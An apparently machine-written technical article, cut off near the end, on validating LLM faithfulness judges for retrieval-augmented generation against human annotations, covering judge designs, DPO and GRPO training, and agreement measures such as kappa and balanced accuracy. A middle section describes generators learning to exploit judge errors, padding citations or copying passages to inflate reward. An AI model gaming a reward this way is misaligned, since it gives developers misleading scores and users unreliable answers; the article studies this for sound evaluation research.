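# Checking LLM faithfulness judges for retrieval-augmented generation against human annotations

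## What does a faithfulness judge do, and why compare it with people?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model, called the generator, uses them to write an answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using RAG: language models cannot answer questions about events after their training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that their training text rarely mentions.

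A generator can make unsupported claims even when it is given relevant passages. A claim is unsupported if the passages contradict it or do not establish it. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators to read 17,790 responses that six models from 2023 had written from supplied texts. The annotators marked at least one unsupported claim in 43.1% of all responses and in 29.1% of those that answered questions. The other responses summarized news or described businesses.

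A faithfulness judge is another language model that labels whether the claims in a generated answer are faithful. A claim is faithful if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are wrong. Developers use the labels to compare systems, hold back bad answers and, increasingly, train the generator itself. These uses assume that the judge's labels roughly match those a careful human reader would give, and researchers test that assumption by having people label the same text.

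### One answer, step by step

In this invented example, a user asks why February sometimes has 29 days, and the search step returns two passages. Passage 1 reads: "The Earth takes about 365.24 days to travel round the Sun. A calendar with 365 days in every year therefore drifts away from the seasons." Passage 2 reads: "To keep the calendar in step, February gains a 29th day every fourth year. Years that end in 00 are an exception: they are leap years only if 400 divides them." The generator writes four sentences, shown here with made-up probabilities from a judge.

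| Sentence in the answer | What the passages offer | Probability of support | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Earth takes about 365.24 days to travel round the Sun. | Passage 1, word for word | 0.99 | supported |
| 2. With 365 days in every year, the calendar would slip by about one day every four years. | Passage 1, plus a little arithmetic | 0.84 | supported |
| 3. February therefore gains a day every fourth year, a rule that Julius Caesar introduced in 45 BC. | Passage 2 for the rule, nothing for Caesar | 0.08 | unsupported |
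| 4. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because 400 does not divide it. | Passage 2 | 0.93 | supported |

The clause about Caesar happens to be true. That does not rescue it, since neither passage mentions Caesar.

To produce such a table, a judge needs units to label. Sentences are the easiest to use, but Es and colleagues use smaller units. They prompt a general model to turn each sentence into one or more short statements, then use a second prompt to have it judge whether the passages support each statement, with a brief explanation before every yes or no. Sentence 3 would become two statements, one about February that passes and one about Caesar that fails. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes much the same pipeline and adds a component that extracts the labels from the model's output and computes the score.

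Other judges return a number. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a family of small checkers that compare a sentence with each document separately, keep the highest score, and count the sentence as supported if that score exceeds 0.5. A single document therefore has to support the whole sentence. A sentence that took the length of the year from passage 1 and the February rule from passage 2 could fail, even though the passages jointly support it, unless someone first joined them into one document. The checkers also score each sentence without the sentences around it, so they would score "It was not a leap year" with no indication of which year "it" is.

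The last step combines the labels into a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts sentences, statements or whole answers. Three of the four sentences here are supported, so the answer scores 0.75 by sentence. It scores 0.80 by statement, the unit Es and colleagues use, because four of its five statements are supported. Judged as a whole, the answer fails because it contains an unsupported claim.

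There is little evidence that finer units give better labels. When *MiniCheck* tested splitting sentences into single facts, accuracy against human labels rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and fell by 1.4 points for the largest of its new checkers, while the cost rose two- to fourfold.

The rule for what counts as a failure matters more. The prompt in *HalluGuard* (2025) marks a claim as hallucinated if the document contradicts it or if nobody could verify it from the document. DeepEval, a popular evaluation tool, counts only contradictions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's faithfulness measure, while a system with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. Under DeepEval's rule, the Caesar clause passes and the leap-year answer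 gets a full score.

### How developers build a judge

The quickest way is to prompt a general model. It needs no training data, and one can change the definition of support by editing a sentence. The form of the request makes a large difference, though. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, distinguish judges that give scores, rankings or selections. Es and colleagues compared two ways of scoring and one direct choice between answers, on 50 questions about recent Wikipedia pages. People had picked the more faithful of two answers to each question. Splitting and checking statements led to the same pick 95% of the time. Asking ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 10 managed 72%, and asking it to choose the better answer managed 54%, barely above a coin toss. (The pairs were easy ones: ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page.)

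Another approach is to fine-tune a model on human labels, which means continuing its training on examples that people have marked. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, to output the unsupported parts of a response, given the response and the passages. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) used the same labels to train much smaller models, with 150 and 396 million parameters. These models give each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability of being unsupported, and join neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. Ideally, such a model would highlight only "a rule that Julius Caesar introduced in 45 BC" in sentence 3.

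The MiniCheck models belong to a third group, small entailment checkers, which judge whether one text follows from another. Human labels of real errors are scarce, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate training examples. In one of its two procedures, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts, and for each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences and another that omits one of them. The first document supports the claim, and the second, after a further check by GPT-4, is used as an example that doesn't. Training on many near-identical documents with opposite labels pushes the model to check every part of a claim.

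The new checkers are attractive because they are cheaper. Labelling a test set of 13,000 cases cost $107 with GPT-4 in 2024 and $0.24 with the largest of the new checkers, at similar accuracy. A training run may need labels for every sentence of several answers to each of thousands of questions, so this difference can decide which judge a developer uses. The groups overlap, however. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from the company Vectara that is small but learned partly from RAGTruth's human labels, and a prompted judge, FaithJudge, whose prompt includes human-annotated summaries of the article under test.

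### What the labels are for

The oldest use of faithfulness judges is scoring models. For its public leaderboard, Vectara has each model summarise a fixed set of articles, runs its own checker over the summaries, and reports the proportion that contain unsupported content. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models and would have been hard to maintain by hand.

A judge can filter responses before they reach the reader, without changing the generator. Niu and colleagues tried this with their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B as the judge on 450 test cases, each with responses from two weaker models. Choosing at random gave a response with unsupported content 52.4% of the time. Choosing the response with fewer flagged spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans reduced it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 cases with no acceptable response.

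Training changes the generator, and there are two common ways to get from labels to an update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works from pairs. Suppose the generator also produces a version of the leap-year answer that leaves Caesar out. The judge gives it 1.0 against 0.75 for the original, so the shorter version becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the original the rejected answer $y_l$. For a prompt $x$, training then minimises

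$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the generator back. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the two scores enters. A pair at 1.0 and 0.75 teaches exactly what a pair at 1.0 and 0.1 would teach, and a wrong label that reverses the order teaches the opposite of what the developer wanted.

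*Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ConsJudge, a method that trains a judge and then uses it to train a generator, both with DPO. The judge first evaluates each set of answers under eight prompts, which combine criteria such as hallucination and completeness in different ways. Its training favours the judgment most similar to the others over the one least similar. The generator then samples four answers to a question, two with retrieved passages and two without, and the judge picks the best and the worst to form a DPO pair. With Llama3-8B as both generator and judge, the generator averaged 65.69 over six test sets, against 63.63 when the judge had not had the DPO training.

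ConsJudge has two limitations as a measure of faithfulness. It compares answers with a reference answer and never with the passages, so its "hallucination" is a contradiction of the reference. Its training also favors judgments that are consistent across eight prompts, so it reinforces a mistake if all eight lead to it. Liu and colleagues did compare the judge's choices with people's on 200 questions, and found that it agreed with them about as much as GLM-4-plus, a much larger model, did.

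Reinforcement learning trains the generator on the judge's score itself. The standard algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The generator writes a group of answers to one question, and the judge scores each. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability. An answer's value relative to the others in its group is therefore what matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies this set-up for RAG, and its reward is the share of sentences that a MiniCheck model classifies as supported.

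Suppose four answers to the February question score 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and the answer in the table is the one that scores 0.75. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are roughly +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Basic GRPO gives every token of an answer that answer's advantage. Training therefore makes the sentence about Caesar slightly more likely, even though the judge labelled it correctly, because two of the other answers scored lower.

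### Why people are the reference, and when errors cost most

Whether a passage supports a sentence depends on what a competent reader may conclude from it, so no instrument can settle the question independently of readers. For example, sentence 2 of the leap-year answer needs a multiplication that passage 1 does not perform, and people have to decide whether this still counts as support and write that decision into their instructions. Tamber and colleagues call human annotation the gold standard, but also time-consuming and expensive. Evaluators therefore usually have people label a sample, run the judge on the same sample, and summarise the match in a figure such as Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) or the false acceptance rate (of the claims people label unsupported, the share that the judge labels supported).

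How closely a judge must match human annotators depends on how its scores are used. For example, a judge might wrongly accept any claim that contains a precise date. On a leaderboard, it would give the leap-year answer 1.0 instead of 0.75. If all the systems write such claims about equally often, the error probably won't change their ranking, and anyone with a human-labelled sample can estimate how far off the scores are.

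In training, the generator can learn to exploit the same error. The error changes the four scores in the GRPO example to 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and raises the advantage of the answer with the Caesar clause from +0.3 to +1. Over thousands of questions, the generator learns that dated claims increase its reward and writes more of them. The judge has not changed, but the claims it tends to misjudge are now far more common than in the sample on which people checked it. Random errors do less harm because they don't push the generator in a consistent direction.

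A model can learn to exploit a faithfulness judge even if the judge has no unusual flaw. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical question-answering model with a faithfulness reward, warns that the model could raise its score by citing many sources per claim in case one fits. Pham and colleagues found that generators trained to increase the share of supported sentences learned to copy from the retrieved passages.

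Researchers anticipated this problem for reward models in general before anyone applied it to RAG. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is partly meant to keep outputs within the range where the reward model is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may not be enough as training proceeds, and experiments with retraining it on the generator's newer outputs. A faithfulness judge could be retrained the same way, but the new outputs would need labels, and another model labelling them may well miss the same errors as the old judge.

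## How is agreement measured, and what can a high figure hide?

Measures of agreement between a judge and human annotators start from a two-by-two table of their labels. Suppose the annotators read 1,000 claims and find 80 unsupported. The judge catches 40 of the 80 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 920.

| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find it unsupported | $a = 40$ | $b = 40$ | 80 |
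| People find it supported | $c = 18$ | $d = 902$ | 920 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts. The last column gives each measure's value for a judge that accepts every claim.

| Measure | Formula | This judge | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | $\frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d}$ | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Detection rate | $\frac{a}{a+b}$ | 50% | 0% |
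| False acceptance rate | $\frac{b}{a+b}$ | 50% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{d}{c+d}\right)$ | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| F1 | $\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$ | 0.58 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$ | 0.55 | 0 |

This judge misses half of the unsupported claims, yet its raw agreement with the human annotations, which many papers call accuracy, is 94.2%. A judge that accepted every claim would score 92.0%, because 920 of the 1,000 claims are supported. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsupported claims that the judge detects with the share of supported claims that it accepts, so the 80 unsupported claims count as much in total as the 920 supported ones.

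F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people agree with (here 40 of 58). F1 depends on which label is the target, and the formula in the table targets unsupported claims. If the target is "supported" instead, $d$ replaces $a$ and the same judge scores 0.97, while a judge that accepts every claim scores 0.96.

Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with $P_e$, the agreement that chance would produce if both sides labelled at random but kept their overall rates. People flag 8% of the claims and the judge flags 5.8%. By chance, both would flag 0.08 × 0.058, or 0.5% of claims, and both would accept 0.92 × 0.942, or 86.7%. So $P_e$ is about 0.871, and

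$$\kappa = \frac{0.942 - 0.871}{1 - 0.871} \approx 0.55.$$

The judge's agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the judge that accepts everything, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.92, so kappa is 0.

Some annotators use grades, such as full, partial and no support. Weighted kappa then treats a disagreement of two grades as worse than a disagreement of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

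Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that people put in grade $i$ and the judge in grade $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected there by chance, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is either $|i-j|$ (linear) or $(i-j)^2$ (quadratic). The choice of weight matters. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with annotators from the US standards institute NIST on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage it cites, and the two gave the same grade 56% of the time. The published counts give a plain kappa of about 0.33, a linear kappa of about 0.43 and a quadratic kappa of about 0.51.

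### When errors are rare

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside RAG. The study turns a coding model's internal activations into short descriptions of what the model is about to program, and one of Anthropic's Claude models judges whether each description fits the code that follows. To check this judge, annotators labelled 130 descriptions, and GPT-5 labelled them as a second judge. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 122 of the 130, or 93.8%, but its kappa was only 0.18. It rejected just one of the eight descriptions that the annotators had rejected. A judge that approved all 130 would also have agreed on 122. Claude agreed on 125, only three more than GPT-5, but it rejected six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

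Eight is a very small number to base this on. If GPT-5 had caught one more bad description, its kappa would have been 0.34.

Kappa can also be high when agreement is lower. *TPA* (2025), which presents a detector for unsupported content, compared Claude Opus 4.6's judgments with human labels for 450 RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B. Agreement was 82% and kappa was 0.64. Good and bad responses were about equally common, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

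Some generators hallucinate more often than others. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if annotators marked anything in it, and reports hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The same judge can therefore get different scores on different generators' answers. The next table keeps the judge's error rates from the 1,000-claim example and changes only the number of unsupported claims.

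| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Raw agreement | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.6% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 94.2% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 74.0% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Only balanced accuracy stays put, which is one reason why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low kappa on such lopsided data. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) traces this problem, known as the kappa paradox, to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 for a judge on two rare kinds of violation and attributes them largely to rarity. This overstates the effect of rarity. With two labels, kappa is negative exactly when $ad < bc$, where $a$ and $d$ count the two kinds of agreement and $b$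 and $c$ the two kinds of disagreement. The same condition puts balanced accuracy below 0.5. Rarity can shrink kappa and make it unstable, but it cannot make kappa negative for a judge that flags the right items more often than chance would.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, but not kappa. For two labels, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, which is raw agreement rescaled. The judge that accepts everything would score 0.84 on PABAK and 0.91 on AC1. The study uses these measures to confirm that annotators rarely disagree, which may be fine, but they can't show whether a judge catches rare errors.

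Publishing the four counts is safest, and it also lets readers see how little data some of the figures are based on. In the example, raw agreement is based on 1,000 labels and is known to within about 1.5 points either way, but the detection rate is based on 80 claims and could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%.

### Responses, sentences and spans

A score for whole responses can't be compared with a score for sentences or spans, even if both describe the same judge on the same text. Suppose the 1,000 claims come in answers of ten, and that unsupported claims and the judge's mistakes both occur independently. About 57% of answers would then contain an unsupported claim. If one flag is enough to fail an answer, the judge detects 66% of these bad answers, compared with 50% of unsupported claims. The rate is higher because some bad answers contain several unsupported claims, and because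 a false flag in a bad answer also counts as a success. But the judge also fails 18% of clean answers, although it wrongly flags only 2% of supported claims. F1 rises from 0.58 for claims to 0.73 for answers, while raw agreement falls from 94% to 73%.

Span scores usually count characters. Precision is the share of the characters the judge flagged that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the judge flagged. In the leap-year answer, a judge that flags the whole of sentence 3 is right at the response and sentence levels, but its span F1 is only 0.64 because the unsupported clause about Caesar makes up 45 of the sentence's 96 characters.

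Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, scored detectors on both whole responses and spans, using a re-annotated version of RAGTruth's test responses. Their detector had an F1 of 0.845 on responses and 0.475 on spans, while LettuceDetect had 0.681 and 0.419. Comparing LettuceDetect's response score with the new detector's span score would make LettuceDetect look better, even though it scored lower on both measures. Yu and colleagues suspect that their detector loses span precision because it often flags whole sentences.

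### Agreement between annotators

Papers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two annotators. The comparison is useful, but a judge can exceed the second figure, which many papers treat as a ceiling. Suppose two annotators each depart from the best label on a random 10% of claims. They agree with each other on 82% of claims (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always gave the best label would agree with each of them on 90%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a model on their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems above annotator agreement.

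A model may agree with humans more often than they agree with each other, but this may not mean much when one label dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), also not about RAG, a model agreed with three experts on 95.7% of items, and the experts agreed with each other on 92.6%. However, the experts' kappa was 0.067. If they used the more common label about equally often, each used it for roughly 96% of items. Giving every item that label would then have matched the experts about as well as the model did.

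### Reporting a rate

Someone who wants to report how often a generator makes unsupported claims needs two figures about the judge: its detection rate $s$ and the share $f$ of supported claims that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is $x$, the judge reports

$$y = s\,x + f\,(1 - x).$$

In the example, the judge reports that 5.8% of claims are unsupported, while people find 8%. The supported claims it wrongly flags partly offset the unsupported claims it misses. A worse judge that wrongly flagged 40 supported claims would report exactly 8%, so a correct total doesn't prove that the labels are correct. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the reported rate.

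When a judge is used to compare two generators, the gap it measures is the true gap multiplied by $s - f$. This difference is known as Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Here it is 0.48, so a true gap of ten points appears as 4.8.

The judge that best preserves differences between systems may not give the most accurate violation rate. Collot and colleagues describe two judges on 1,000 cases with 83 violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and judge B 57%, but B raises about half as many false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, and also on kappa when it is calculated from the counts. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and better preserves differences between systems. Without a correction, however, B would report a violation rate of 11.6%, which is closer to the true rate of 8.3% than A's 19.6%.

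### Ranking systems

A judge that shrinks every gap between systems' scores by the same factor still ranks the systems correctly. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares such a judge to a very strict teacher who gives marks that are too low but ranks the class correctly. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out when each system's score is an average of many labels.

The standard measure is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of system pairs that the judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's $\rho$ compares the systems' ranks instead. A high $\tau$ can hide disagreement about individual items. Thakur and colleagues found a $\tau$ above 0.79 between GPT-4o's ranking of the submitted systems and the ranking by NIST's annotators, which means that about nine pairs in ten were in the same order. But GPT-4o graded as no support only about 39% of the items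 that the annotators did.

This fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose 8% of one generator's claims are unsupported, mostly in subtle ways, and the judge detects half of them. Another generator has 6% unsupported claims, mostly blatant, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the false-alarm rate is the same for both, the judge flags 5.8% of the first generator's claims and 7.2% of the second's, so the generator with fewer unsupported claims ranks worse.

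A judge's kappa is a poor guide to how well it will rank systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges choose between pairs of chatbot replies on which users had already voted. The test measured general preference and used no retrieved passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a $\tau$ of 0.89, which means it misordered two of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower kappa, 0.20, and misordered six, while GPT-6 Luna, at 0.05, misordered 15.

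A program can rank systems fairly well without checking support. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) built a baseline for their RAG benchmark from word matching and answer length. On a task about judging the credibility of news articles, its $\tau$ with the official ranking was 0.53, compared with 0.40 and 0.43 for two language models. The language models did better on a version of $\tau$ that gives more weight to the top systems. Farzi and colleagues treat agreement on labels and agreement on rankings as separate measures, and a high figure for rankings is no reason to trust the labels.

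### Choosing training pairs

Both DPO and GRPO compare answers to the same question, so a reward judge has to rank those answers correctly. A judge can have a high overall correlation with human ratings without being able to do this, because some questions are easy enough that almost every answer is good, and others are hard enough that almost every answer is poor. A judge that only tells easy questions from hard ones will correlate with human ratings, but it can't pick the best of four answers to the same question.

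Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four candidate answers each. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, the score gives no reason to prefer any of them.

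The figures to ask for in a reward judge are how often it ranks two answers to the same question as people do and how often it gives a tie. Landesberg measured both, though for selection rather than training, and without retrieved passages. Asking the judge to compare the two answers directly may improve both figures. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

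## Does "faithful" mean supported by the passages or true?

Agreement figures mean little if the judge and the annotators are answering different questions. A faithfulness judge checks whether the passages support a claim, while a correctness judge checks whether the claim is true, whatever the passages say. These two questions are easy to confuse because they usually have the same answer.

To get an example of every combination, suppose passage 2 in the leap-year example were wrong and read, "February gains a 29th day in every year that 4 divides, without exception."

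| Claim | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? | Faithfulness judge | Correctness judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth takes about 365.24 days to travel round the Sun. | yes | yes | accept | accept |
| 1900 was a leap year. | yes | no | accept | reject |
| Julius Caesar introduced the four-year rule. | no | yes | reject | accept |
| Napoleon introduced the four-year rule. | no | no | reject | reject |

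A faithfulness judge that draws on its own knowledge can misjudge the two middle rows. It may accept the unsupported Caesar claim because the claim is true (a false acceptance), or reject the supported claim about 1900 because the claim is false (a false alarm). Many test sets would not reveal either mistake. If every supported claim in a set is true and every unsupported claim is false, a judge can get a perfect score by checking only truth, without using the passages.

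The same ambiguity affects evaluations of generators. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, notes that a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the supplied information or ignored it and happened to be right.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. For an answer $a$ and a reference $R$, a value of 1 marks a hallucination:

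$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \not\models c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and untrue})]$$

Under $y_{\text{faith}}$, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not establish. Under $y_{\text{fact}}$, it fails if a claim contradicts the reference or makes a specific false statement. The second definition works for their data, where the references are short answers that they take to be right, but not when the reference is wrong. If the faulty passage 2 is the reference, "1900 was a leap year" fails because it is false, and "1900 was not a leap year" fails because it contradicts the passage.

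### Rubrics that mix the two questions

Sometimes the judge's instructions cause the confusion. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six hallucination detectors, including a judge that checks each claim against "the provided context and general knowledge". The formula for the judge's score, however, is the share of claims that the context supports. The Caesar claim fails against the context but passes against general knowledge, and the 1900 claim does the reverse, so two judges could follow this prompt carefully and give opposite labels.

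HalluScan can't show how much harm the prompt does. Its reference labels come from comparing answers with the datasets' answer keys, so they measure correctness, and the judge barely beat chance on them. The judge's AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a hallucinated answer above a sound one, was 0.51 even after Cherif reversed the judge's scores, which had been in the wrong direction.

The faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own outputs, lets an answer use outside knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires it to rely on the context. This rule is sensible for a mixture of tasks, but a judge that applies it to RAG has to infer that the answer must rely on the retrieved passages.

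Valjakka and colleagues measured how a judge's agreement with human labels changes when it is asked about correctness instead of faithfulness. They had three small models each answer 300 questions, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers for correctness. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two. Seven judges then labelled the same answers under a faithfulness prompt and a correctness prompt. On the answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4's kappa with the annotator was 0.31 under the faithfulness prompt and 0.78 under the correctness prompt. Its false alarms fell from 110 to 20, while the bad answers it missed rose from 1 to 13. A separate check with GPT-5-mini found that the difference came from the criterion rather than the prompt's length or structure.

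Many false alarms were correct answers that added a true detail missing from the short reference. When the researchers removed such details from answers, the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

These are errors only if one wants correctness labels. GPT-5.4 may have done what the faithfulness prompt asked. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.76. That stability looks better, but it might mean that the model was checking truth all along. Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect faithfulness labels, so their data can't show which model is the better judge for RAG.

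One remedy is to ask about each kind of error separately. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a prompt for factual contradiction that does not count merely unsupported claims as errors. A RAG prompt instead needs to test whether the passages support a claim, even if that means failing a true claim or passing a false one.

### Accepting what the judge already knows

Clear instructions may not be enough, because a judge can't easily ignore facts learned in training. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges detect true claims that the source article doesn't contain. They added a short description to a name in correct news summaries. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, for example, adding "a city of the United Kingdom" introduces a true claim,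 while "a city in America" introduces a false one. Judges had to classify each of 1,336 summaries as having no addition, a true addition or a false addition, and the three groups were roughly equal in size.

GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the three groups, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Prompting it to reason step by step made it more likely to label a true addition as no hallucination. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors under that prompt. In 19 of them, GPT-4o labeled the addition as no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as coming from the article. Two versions of a method that retrieves evidence from the article and, separately, from a knowledge source corrected 9 and 11 of these 19 errors. The better version raised GPT-4o's F1 on the whole set to 0.50.

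GPT-4o is now an old model, and sorting summaries into three groups is harder than a yes-or-no check for support. Whether readers would object to "a city of the United Kingdom" is also debatable. A rubric can allow common knowledge, but it should define what counts, because a language model can draw on far more facts than most readers know.

### Rejecting what the judge disbelieves

Qi and colleagues assume that news articles are true, so their test contains no claims that are supported but false. Testing such claims requires altering the evidence. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade answers against them. One altered reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, so a judge should pass an answer that names Russell and fail one that names Shere Khan.

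The table shows how often five of the judges followed the altered reference on general questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ). The replacements here are random answers of the same type, so many are absurd.

| Judge | Accepts the matching false answer: general | science | Rejects the true answer: general | science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 47.1% | 64.6% | 23.1% |
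| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 14.7% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 94.4% | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected an answer that matched the reference if both were false. Qwen-2.5-72B often made the opposite mistake as well, accepting 77% of true answers to the science questions even though the reference contradicted them. Mistakes were less common when the replacements were more plausible, with GPT-4o accepting 71% of the matching answers to general questions.

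The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the loss of accuracy, which almost disappeared when the altered reference matched the answer a judge would have given. Judges were also more likely to make mistakes when the replacement was a famous person, and less likely when the question was about a fact that changes quickly.

Prompting helped only in part. Switching to random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37 points on the general questions. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 22.5 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 40 points. On the science questions, step-by-step reasoning increased the loss from 49 to 66 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had appealed to world knowledge in all of them.

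GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points on every dataset, which suggests that this problem isn't a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, although Lee and colleagues call it one. The test's format may also exaggerate the problem for RAG, because grading answers as "correct" or "incorrect" encourages the judges to assess truth, and a wrong name with no context is easier to dismiss than a passage that explains its claim. A developer could run the same test on passages by changing a date in one, then checking that the judge accepts answers with the new date and rejects those with the old one.

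### Do models make more mistakes with input they do not believe?

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied generators in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, but their most useful result concerns judges. They turned each of a set of questions about local Czech and Slovak knowledge into one to nine short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They then made counterfactual versions by swapping in other names, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented ones, for a total of 2,847 inputs. Nine open-weight models wrote each input out as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge scored how faithful the sentences were to the input, from 1 to 5.

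The researchers also had the generators classify each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, and the small ones were close to the 33% expected from guessing. In many cases, then, the input did not contradict anything the generator had firmly learned.

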